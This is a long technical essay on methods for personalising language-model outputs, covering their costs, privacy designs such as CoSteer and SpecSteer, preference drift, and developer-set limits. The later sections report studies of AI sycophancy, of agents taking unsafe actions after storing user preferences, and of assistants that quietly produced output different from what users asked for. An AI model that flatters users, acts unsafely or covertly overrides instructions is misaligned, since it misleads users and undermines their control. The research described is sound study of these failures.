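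Amplifying a preference prompt takes two runs of the base model per token. It needs no second model, but each run needs its own cache of intermediate results, so that the whole text isn't reprocessed at every step. For a model built like Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so a 2,000-token conversation occupies roughly 260 MB, and the second run doubles that. This extra memory grows with the number of conversations in progress. PAD's reward model needs caches too, but all users of a server share its weights. MATO takes more computation than either, because four preferences require six runs per token: one for each preference, one with all of them and one with none. A server can process several runs in parallel, so waiting time may grow less than computation.

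Persona-judge took 8.82 seconds with one objective, 8.91 with two and 9.13 with three. The rise of 0.31 seconds is smaller than the error ranges that Zhang and colleagues report. The time hardly grows because the method never uses more than two prompted copies of the model, however many preferences their prompts contain. Zhang and colleagues give no time for the unsteered model, so the computation that the method adds has to be calculated. Each round takes four runs of the draft and one of the judge. If the judge keeps 60% of the proposals, the round yields 2.3 tokens, or about 2.2 runs per token. If it keeps 80%, the method takes 1.5 runs per token. Persona-judge therefore probably needs about as much computation as amplifying a prompt.

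### A service with a million users

The table shows the estimated computation and storage for a service built on an 8-billion-parameter model. The estimates assume two bytes per stored number and a 200-character preference description.

| Approach | One-off training | Annotated choices | Storage per user | Computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference prompt | none | none | 200 bytes | one run |
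| Amplified prompt | none | none | 200 bytes | two runs |
| Persona-judge | none | none | 200 bytes | about 2.2 runs |
| PAD | one reward model | about 225,000 examples in total | 200 bytes | three runs |
| Drift | none | 50 to 100 per user | 82 bytes | one run, plus eight of a small model |
| CARD | group adapters, two matrices and a vector per user | none, but needs past writing | 256 bytes | one run and a small correction |
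| Separate adapter for each user | a million adapters | past writing or choices | 42 MB | one run, after loading the adapter |

Storage is a serious problem only in the last row. Song and colleagues describe each CARD user with 128 numbers, so a million users fit into about a quarter of a gigabyte. A million adapters with the LoRA settings that Chen and colleagues used for PAD's reward model would fill 42 terabytes, and the server would have to keep swapping them in and out.

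For a large service, training takes much less computation than generating answers. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. If each of PAD's 225,000 examples contains 600 tokens, three passes over the data take as much computation as generating 1.2 billion tokens. Suppose a service has a million users and gives each of them ten answers of 300 tokens a day, or 3 billion tokens in total. One extra model run per token then uses as much computation as PAD's training in under ten hours. At this scale, a training-free method saves almost no computation. Its main advantage is that the service can handle a new preference without anyone first collecting data and training a model.

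Personal adapters can require less computation than their reputation suggests. Training one on 100 texts of 300 tokens, with five passes, takes as much computation as generating 450,000 tokens. An extra run per token adds the equivalent of 3,000 tokens a day for this user, so it takes 150 days to reach the same total. An adapter can therefore save computation, though not storage, for someone with stable tastes, but it uses more computation if those tastes change every month.

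A prompt adds little computation only if it is short. Processing a prompt token takes about as much arithmetic as generating a token, so a 50-token description adds little to a 300-token answer, but a 10,000-token history adds more than 30 times the arithmetic of generating the answer. The server can cache the processed history between requests, but this takes more than a gigabyte per user for as long as it keeps the cache.

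### Access to token probabilities

Decoding methods need more access than companies usually give to their strongest models. People use these models through an app or API that returns finished text and, at most, the probabilities of a few top tokens.

PAD and ARGS come closest to working with such an interface because they rescore only the ten most likely tokens. But the user's program must also be able to choose the next token. Without support from the provider, it would have to request one token at a time and send the text back after each one. At 0.2 seconds per request, a 300-token answer would take a minute.

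Amplifying a prompt is harder with only a short list of token probabilities, because the method needs each token's probability both with and without the prompt. If a token appears only on the prompted list, the ratio between the two can't be calculated, and such tokens are often the ones that best fit the preference. Persona-judge needs the full probability distributions to draw a replacement after rejecting a token. Methods that edit activations need access to the model's internals, which closed services don't provide.

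That leaves prompting and re-ranking. A user's program can request ten answers and pick one with its own reward model. This takes ten times as much computation as generating one answer, though the requests can run in parallel. Re-ranking works only if a suitable answer is among the ten, so it makes sense to put the preference in the prompt as well.

Both providers and developers who run an open-weight model themselves can use any of these methods. Two recent designs suggest what a provider might offer users who don't want to share their history.

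### CoSteer: a small private model steers a large one

Both designs put a small model on the user's device, where it can read private records, and leave the large model in the cloud. The small model isn't enough on its own. In a pilot study for *SpecSteer*, models with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters had access to users' past texts, through retrieval, fine-tuning or both. Models with 32 billion parameters and no personal information still scored higher on 22 of 24 measures.

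Lv, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSteer*, use the small model to measure the effect of the history and apply that effect to the large model:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_{\text{large}}(a) + k \log \frac{\pi_{\text{small}}(a \mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{small}}(a)}$$

For every token, the cloud sends its logits to the device. The device runs the small model with and without the history, combines the results, picks a token and sends it back.

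Lv and colleagues don't set $k$ directly. They adapt Amulet's procedure and revise the policy 20 times per token. As with Amulet, these rounds do nothing except determine the contrast strength. Starting from $k_0 = 0$, substitution into their update rule gives

$$k_t = \frac{\alpha\,(k_0 + \dots + k_{t-1}) + \beta t + k_{t-1}/\eta}{\lambda t + 1/\eta}$$

With the paper's defaults ($\alpha = \lambda = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $\eta = 10$), the strength is 0.48 after one round and about 1.8 after 20. The device could get the same probabilities in one step by using a strength of 1.8.

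It would also save a lot of time. The table shows speeds and ROUGE-1 (word-overlap) scores for a 7-billion-parameter model steered by a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Tokens per second | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model without the history | 23.88 | 39.81 | 30.15 | 27.64 |
| CoSteer, 20 rounds | 9.44 | 42.98 | 32.72 | 25.93 |
| CoSteer, one round | 13.73 | 41.79 | 31.46 | 27.33 |
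| CoSteer, stopping early | 20.65 | 40.97 | 29.94 | 26.48 |
| Large model with the history | – | 44.50 | 33.83 | 28.82 |

At the speeds Lv and colleagues report, a token takes 42 milliseconds without steering, 73 with one round and 106 with 20 rounds. The extra rounds therefore add 33 milliseconds, slightly more than all the rest of the steering. This doesn't support their claim that the rounds take negligible time and that data transmission causes the slowdown. Transmission is still a burden, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, the cloud sends 0.3 MB for each token, or 90 MB for a 300-token answer.

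The version that stops early avoids most of this traffic. The large model finishes the answer alone once its confidence has been high for several tokens in a row. This brings the speed close to normal but loses much of the benefit. On reviews and topic writing, the scores fall below those of the large model without any history.

Five doctoral students rated ten texts per task from 1 to 5. Compared with the large model alone, CoSteer raised the personalisation score from 3.80 to 3.90 on abstracts, from 3.40 to 3.80 on reviews and from 3.55 to 4.15 on topic writing, but the overall quality score for reviews fell from 4.15 to 3.90. In this test, the large model with the full history had the highest ratings on every task, so keeping the history private reduced quality somewhat.

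### SpecSteer: fewer exchanges and a faster answer

*SpecSteer* aims at the same combination of models but reduces the traffic with speculative decoding. The small model, which sees the history, drafts several tokens and sends only those tokens to the cloud. The cloud runs the large model and a copy of the small model that has no history. It keeps a drafted token $a$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(a)}{\lambda\, \pi_{\text{small}}(a)}\right)$$

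The private probabilities cancel out of this test. The target is the large model's distribution multiplied by $\pi_{\text{small}}(a \mid \text{history})/\pi_{\text{small}}(a)$, and the ordinary acceptance test divides the target by the draft's probability, $\pi_{\text{small}}(a \mid \text{history})$. The number $\lambda$ stands in for a normalising constant that neither side can compute alone.

Suppose the small model, using the user's history, drafts "Gino's", the user's regular restaurant, with a probability of 0.6. Without the history, the small model gives the name a probability of 0.001 and the large model gives it 0.002. Ordinary speculative decoding would keep the name 0.3% of the time, because the large model gives it a much lower probability than the draft did. With $\lambda = 0.5$, SpecSteer always keeps it, because the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the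 small model does without the history. If the small model without the history gave a word 0.2 and the large model gave it only 0.02, SpecSteer would keep the word 20% of the time.

After a rejection, the cloud subtracts the small model's logits from the large model's and sends the 32 highest results to the device, which adds its private part and draws a token. As described, this step might leave out the best candidates. A sensible token with a high probability under both models has a small difference, while a very improbable token can have a large one if its probability is even lower under the small model. Sending the large model's 32 most probable tokens would be safer.

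The table shows what happens at different values of $\lambda$ with models of 0.6 and 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Drafted tokens kept | Relative speed | ROUGE-1, reviews | ROUGE-1, topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model without the history | – | 1.00 | 31.18 | 29.46 |
| Ordinary speculative decoding | 29–40% | 0.98 | 31.24 | 29.08 |
| SpecSteer, λ = 1 | 37–43% | 1.12 | 33.68 | 30.45 |
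| SpecSteer, λ = 0.5 | 53–57% | 1.74 | 33.03 | 30.79 |
| SpecSteer, λ = 0.1 | 74–86% | 2.36 | 32.38 | 29.85 |

The advertised 2.36-fold speedup comes from the last row, while the paper's main quality results use $\lambda = 0.5$, where the speedup is 1.74. Lowering $\lambda$ lets the small model write more of the text. At zero, the cloud would accept every drafted token and the large model would contribute nothing. A speedup is still unusual in this field, where most methods make a model slower. CoSteer ran at 0.43 times the normal speed in the same test.

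*SpecSteer* also estimates that writing 100 tokens with a 10,000-token history takes 6.64 trillion operations if the large model reads the history, and 2.50 trillion with SpecSteer at $\lambda = 0.5$. The first figure is much too low if the history has not been cached. At two operations per parameter and token, a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 640 trillion operations just to read the history, whereas the small model needs 12 trillion. The saving without a cache would therefore be far greater than the paper's estimate.

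In both designs, the history stays on the device, but the chosen or drafted tokens go to the cloud, so the provider still sees "Gino's". Both also need the provider to cooperate by sharing logits with the device or, for SpecSteer, hosting a copy of the small model as well.

### When a preference changes

All these computation and storage requirements recur if the preference changes. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fleet Pilot* that real preferences may shift within days or hours, and that many users have fewer than ten recorded interactions to learn from. How much work an update takes depends on where the method stores the preference.

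| Method | The preference shifts | Two preferences conflict | A new preference appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference prompt | edit the text | the model decides, unless the text sets a priority | add a phrase |
| Amplified prompt | edit the text, perhaps retune the strength | adjust the strengths | write a prompt and test a strength |
| Persona-judge | edit the prompts | the copies take turns | add it to one of the prompts |
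| One reward model per quality | change the weights | change the weights | collect comparisons and train another model |
| PAD | edit the description | describe the compromise | edit the description, or retrain if it is unlike the training data |
| Drift | wait for new choices | opposing choices cancel out | write an attribute prompt and rescore past choices |
| CARD | fit the user's vector again | one vector has to cover both | fit the vector again, and perhaps retrain the shared parts |
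| Adapter for each user | retrain | retrain on examples of the compromise | retrain |

Methods that use a stated preference adapt as soon as the user changes it, but methods that infer preferences from past choices adapt more slowly because the old choices outnumber the new ones. If a user chose longer answers 60 times and then starts to prefer short ones, a method like Drift, which counts every choice equally, needs about 60 new choices just to bring the weight on length back to zero.

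A simple remedy is to give older choices less weight. If each new choice multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9, choices made since the change hold more than half of the total weight after seven rounds. But the total weight then never exceeds that of ten new choices, and Drift needed 50 to 100 choices to reach its best accuracy. A factor of 0.98 raises the limit to 50, but the new choices then need about 35 rounds to outweigh the old ones. Reducing the weights quickly also makes it easier for a few careless clicks to distort the results. Users can avoid the wait by stating the change ("keep it short from now on"), provided that the system lets a statement override earlier choices.

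Du and colleagues' method, FleetPilot, updates its record without training. For each past exchange, it runs the model twice on the request and reply, once with related records from the same user and once with records from other people. It stores the difference between the two runs' activations at two points in a layer. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar past exchanges, averages their stored differences and adds the average to the model's activations.

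Adding an exchange to the record takes only a few runs of the model. If each difference has 4,096 numbers, 100 exchanges take 1.6 MB, much less than an adapter but thousands of times more than CARD's vector. On news headlines, FleetPilot reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.182, compared with 0.178 for an adapter per user and at most 0.167 for past examples in the prompt. FleetPilot also puts such examples in its prompt, so it needs computation and storage beyond what they require.

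FleetPilot selects past exchanges by similarity, without favouring recent ones. If six of eight retrieved exchanges reflect an old wish for long answers and two reflect a new wish for short ones, and all the differences are equally strong, the average still points towards long answers at half strength. Adapters performed better with changing data than Du and colleagues' argument suggests. When Du and colleagues divided the headline test into three periods, personal adapters scored higher than examples in the prompt in all three.

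Conflicting preferences are harder to handle than changing ones because the newer preference need not replace the older one. Someone may want brief answers at work and long ones at home, and a system that treats this as a change of mind will keep switching and be wrong each time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector may be too limited for diverse or evolving preferences, and that nobody can interpret its individual numbers. A user can add "at work" to "prefers short answers" in a text profile, but can't make that correction to one of CARD's 128 numbers.

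### What deployed assistants use

Consumer products rely on the simplest of these options. In its 2025 post about the withdrawn ChatGPT update, OpenAI pointed users to custom instructions and announced plans for real-time feedback and a choice of default personalities. ChatGPT can also remember details across conversations. A product can give the model both custom instructions and remembered details as text before the request, which is a form of preference prompting.

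An instruction stays in force until the user edits it, even if they wrote it a year ago and have forgotten it. A memory may record a preference that lasted only a week, such as wanting simple recipes while the user's kitchen was under repair. Storing the date and occasion with each memory would take a few more bytes and help the model tell lasting preferences from passing ones.

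## Preferences a system should not simply follow

In most of the experiments so far, an answer scores higher the more closely it fits the user's preference. This makes sense for length or tone, but one of the eight preferences on which Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested Amulet is "sycophantic", and the method amplifies flattery in the same way as brevity. On Llama 3.1 8B, Amulet raised the average score for this preference from 0.34 to 0.61, the largest gain of the eight, while a plain request for flattery left it at 0.34. The score measures how well an answer follows the instruction, so an answer that praises a terrible idea can score highly.

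Amplification affects the content of an answer as well as its tone. Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into one company's shares, and the model's first word is either "Yes" or "No". Without a preference prompt, "Yes" has a probability of 20%. A request for flattery raises it to 30%, so the model still usually advises against the idea. At a contrast strength of 5.6, which Amulet reaches after 60 rounds, the probability rises to 84%. Amplifying the log-ratio strengthens false reassurance along with kinder phrasing, because the request makes both more likely.

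Amulet penalises policies that stray too far, but it measures the distance from the model already prompted with the request for flattery. Even a very large penalty only lowers the contrast strength to 1, which is equivalent to simply prompting the model with the request.

Many people might ask for a "supportive" assistant, though few ask for flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values like supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, some to favour each value and some to favour its opposite. Copies trained to favour the values agreed when they should have objected 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to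 favour the opposites. For "supportiveness" the gap was 6 points. The researchers had picked these 20 values because a model judge applying them tended to prefer sycophantic answers, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, a reward model for a pleasant quality can evidently reward agreement without anyone intending it.

Methods that infer preferences from choices can pick up the same tendency. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, this gap grew from 9 points to 23. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the gap for such claims was −2 points, so the tendency depends on who chooses and what researchers ask them to do.

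### What personal context does to an answer

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 students, who each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without context, and the change in percentage points when the model was given either a student's conversations or a short memory profile drawn from them.

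| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction matters more than the facts about the user. Some of the effect doesn't depend on personal information, since long conversations unrelated to the user raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

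Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invite unwarranted agreement, each written for an invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it.

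In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much higher figures after searching for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail. Across 18 models, the median failure rate for sycophancy was 97.8% when a model counted as failing if any of three answers deferred to the user's stored beliefs, and about 87% on the first attempt alone. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the search selected the hardest cases. It is more informative that five of the models failed only about 30% of the time on the same questions when the researchers removed the memories.

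Personal context can also make answers less accurate even when the user hasn't stated a false belief. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, chose factual questions that resembled a user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from them. Small models played pupils taught by larger models. When the teacher had the user's history, the pupils' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average than with an ordinary teacher. However, the ordinary teachers were told to explain in detail, as if to a beginner, while the personalised ones were told to be concise, which may account for part of the difference.

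The consequences are more serious when a model acts on the user's behalf. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that noted a user's preferences during routine clean-up jobs, such as a wish not to be asked for confirmation. When the agents later faced high-stakes tasks, these notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to 66–81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Claude Opus 4.7. In another test, the user asked the agent to prioritise speed "here", but only 32 of the 575 resulting notes limited this preference to that task. The preference was reasonable when the user expressed it but became harmful when applied everywhere. Personal details can also weaken refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), adding a description of the user to an agent's memories raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 7%, with the largest increases for self-harm and medical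 advice.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) found assistants that used what they remembered about a user to contest new instructions. Some objected openly, while others completed the task but quietly produced something different from what the user had asked for. The paper recommends that assistants take a user's history into account but let the user's present choice decide.

These studies supplied the personal context as ordinary text, which corresponds to a contrast strength of 1. Amplifying that context would probably worsen the same problems, but by an unknown amount.

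### Amplifying a stereotype

If a preference prompt describes who the user is as well as what they want, amplifying it also exaggerates whatever the model associates with such people. Suppose a user asks for career suggestions, and the model gives "nurse" and "engineer" equal probabilities. If the user mentions that she is a woman, "nurse" becomes twice as likely as "engineer". At a contrast strength of 2 it is four times as likely, and at 4 it is 16 times as likely. Because of a mild association in the training text, the model would then almost always choose "nurse" over "engineer", although the user never expressed an interest in nursing.

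The same control can weaken the association. In He and colleagues' formula, setting $\lambda$ to −0.5 halves the contrast strength, so "nurse" is only 1.4 times as likely as "engineer". At $\lambda = -1$, the remark has no influence on the probabilities. This can't remove a stereotype that the model applies without the remark or infers from other clues in the request, such as a name. It also removes useful information. For example, a woman who mentions she is pregnant while asking about a medicine needs the model to take that into account.

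A developer could set how strongly each fact about a user affects the response, but the right setting depends on the question. A user's sex, for example, matters for some medical questions but rarely for career advice. Leaving such facts out of the user's profile is not enough either, because, as Gârbacea points out, a model can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences.

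### Who should set the limits

Gârbacea argues that individual preferences should replace pooled ones. A pooled model doesn't suit someone whose preferences on formality, detail and style are all in the minority. Surveys may miss this problem because satisfied users have never tried an assistant that suited them better. She also thinks pooling reduces the variety of opinion, and cites research in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

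In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models...*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) made an early case for limits. They accept that personalisation could make models more useful and less dominated by a few developers' norms. But they warn that, without limits, it could reinforce biases, invade privacy and exploit vulnerable people, and they ask who should set those limits. These harms can affect other people as well as users who might regret getting what they asked for.

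The two positions are closer than they sound, because Gârbacea also wants "bounded personalization". She would let users choose style, tone, length and level of expertise. She would require safeguards for value-laden topics and vulnerable users, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. She bases these distinctions on whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects others.

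Flattery is a difficult case for this test. False praise for a business plan may hurt only the person who asked for it, so the test would allow it, yet Gârbacea lists accuracy among the things that no preference should change. A better reason to require accuracy is her observation that people also have preferences about their preferences. Someone who asks for encouragement usually also wants the business to succeed, and would object to praise that led to bankruptcy. This supports giving an honest verdict in an encouraging tone, without requiring the developer to overrule the user's deeper aims. The argument is weaker for someone who understands the risk and still doesn't want to hear about it.

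Harm is also hard to define with universal rules. Diaconescu and colleagues object to a single standard for toxic language because people's judgments of it vary with their identity and experience. A fixed threshold can therefore silence a minority, much as pooled training can. But a user's tolerance for insults doesn't make an insult aimed at someone else harmless. A sensible compromise might let users set how much rough language they see, while the developer keeps control over threats and harassment directed at others.

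### Where a developer can enforce a limit

With a reward model, a developer can add a penalty that the user can't change:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v) + w\, r_{\text{user}}(v) - c\, h(v)$$

Here $h$ is a harm score from a separate model and $c$ is its weight, which the developer sets. The user controls only $r_{\text{user}}$. But a large enough $w$ can outweigh the penalty. In the savings example, suppose the penalty on "Yes" is 3 and the user's taste for flattery gives "Yes" a reward 1 higher than "No". "No" is more likely than "Yes" until $w$ reaches about 4.4, and less likely after that. The developer therefore also has to cap $w$, or rule out tokens above a certain harm score before adding the user's reward.

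Current methods don't generally work this way. MOD, GenARM and PARM let the user set the weight on harmlessness, so a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness gives harmlessness none. The classifier-guided method that Diaconescu and colleagues tested does subtract a toxicity score, but weights it by the user's sensitivity. A fixed penalty would also depend on how well the model behind it detects harm. Toxic words are fairly easy to spot in an unfinished answer, but a false "Yes" looks just like a true one, and a small harm model may encode less knowledge of the subject than the base model does.

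Methods that use only the model's own probabilities have no separate harm score, so their limits have to come from the base model's training, the developer's instructions and a cap on the contrast strength. Instructions alone may not be enough. Suppose the model is run with and without a request for flattery, and both runs include a rule requiring honest financial advice. The rule reduces the probability of "Yes" to 10% with the request and 5% without it. A contrast strength of 5.6 raises the probability to 78% despite the rule, while a strength of 2 raises it to 19%.

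The developer could instead run the model separately with the rule, give the rule's effect a fixed strength, and add it to the effect of the user's preferences, as Context Steering does with several contexts. This would be the training-free counterpart of a fixed penalty. It would have the same weakness as every log-ratio, because amplifying "correct false claims" favours text that sounds like a correction, whether or not the claim is false.

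In Persona-judge, both prompts have to include the developer's rule, because the two copies of the model take turns as judge. A judge with a fixed role could set a firmer limit. Under the lenient version of speculative decoding, with $l = 0.5$, no token can become more than twice as likely as the judge would make it. But this limit applies to each token separately, so a ten-token phrase can still become up to 1,024 times as likely.

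Another option is to control when personalisation applies. Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the model's activations, when the user's history is likely to make a factual answer wrong. The program then removes the history's effect. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, a version of this method raised accuracy on factual questions from 17% to 75%, while accuracy on personal questions fell only from 47% to 46%. But the two kinds of question came from different datasets, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the type of question rather than the risk of error. If so, it may misjudge a request such as "given my condition, is this medicine safe?", which is both factual and personal.

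Withholding memories is a cruder approach. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories that closely resembled the question, the average failure rate for sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which models failed to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Instructing models to judge each memory's relevance, and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts, gave a better balance.

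Either family can add a check on the finished answer, which avoids having to judge fragments. A second model, which doesn't see the user's profile, could look for false claims and dangerous advice and send the answer back if it finds any. This takes extra computation, and the user can't safely read the answer until the check is complete. The check also works only if the developer controls the program. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the check, the penalty or the instruction, leaving only the limits trained into the weights.
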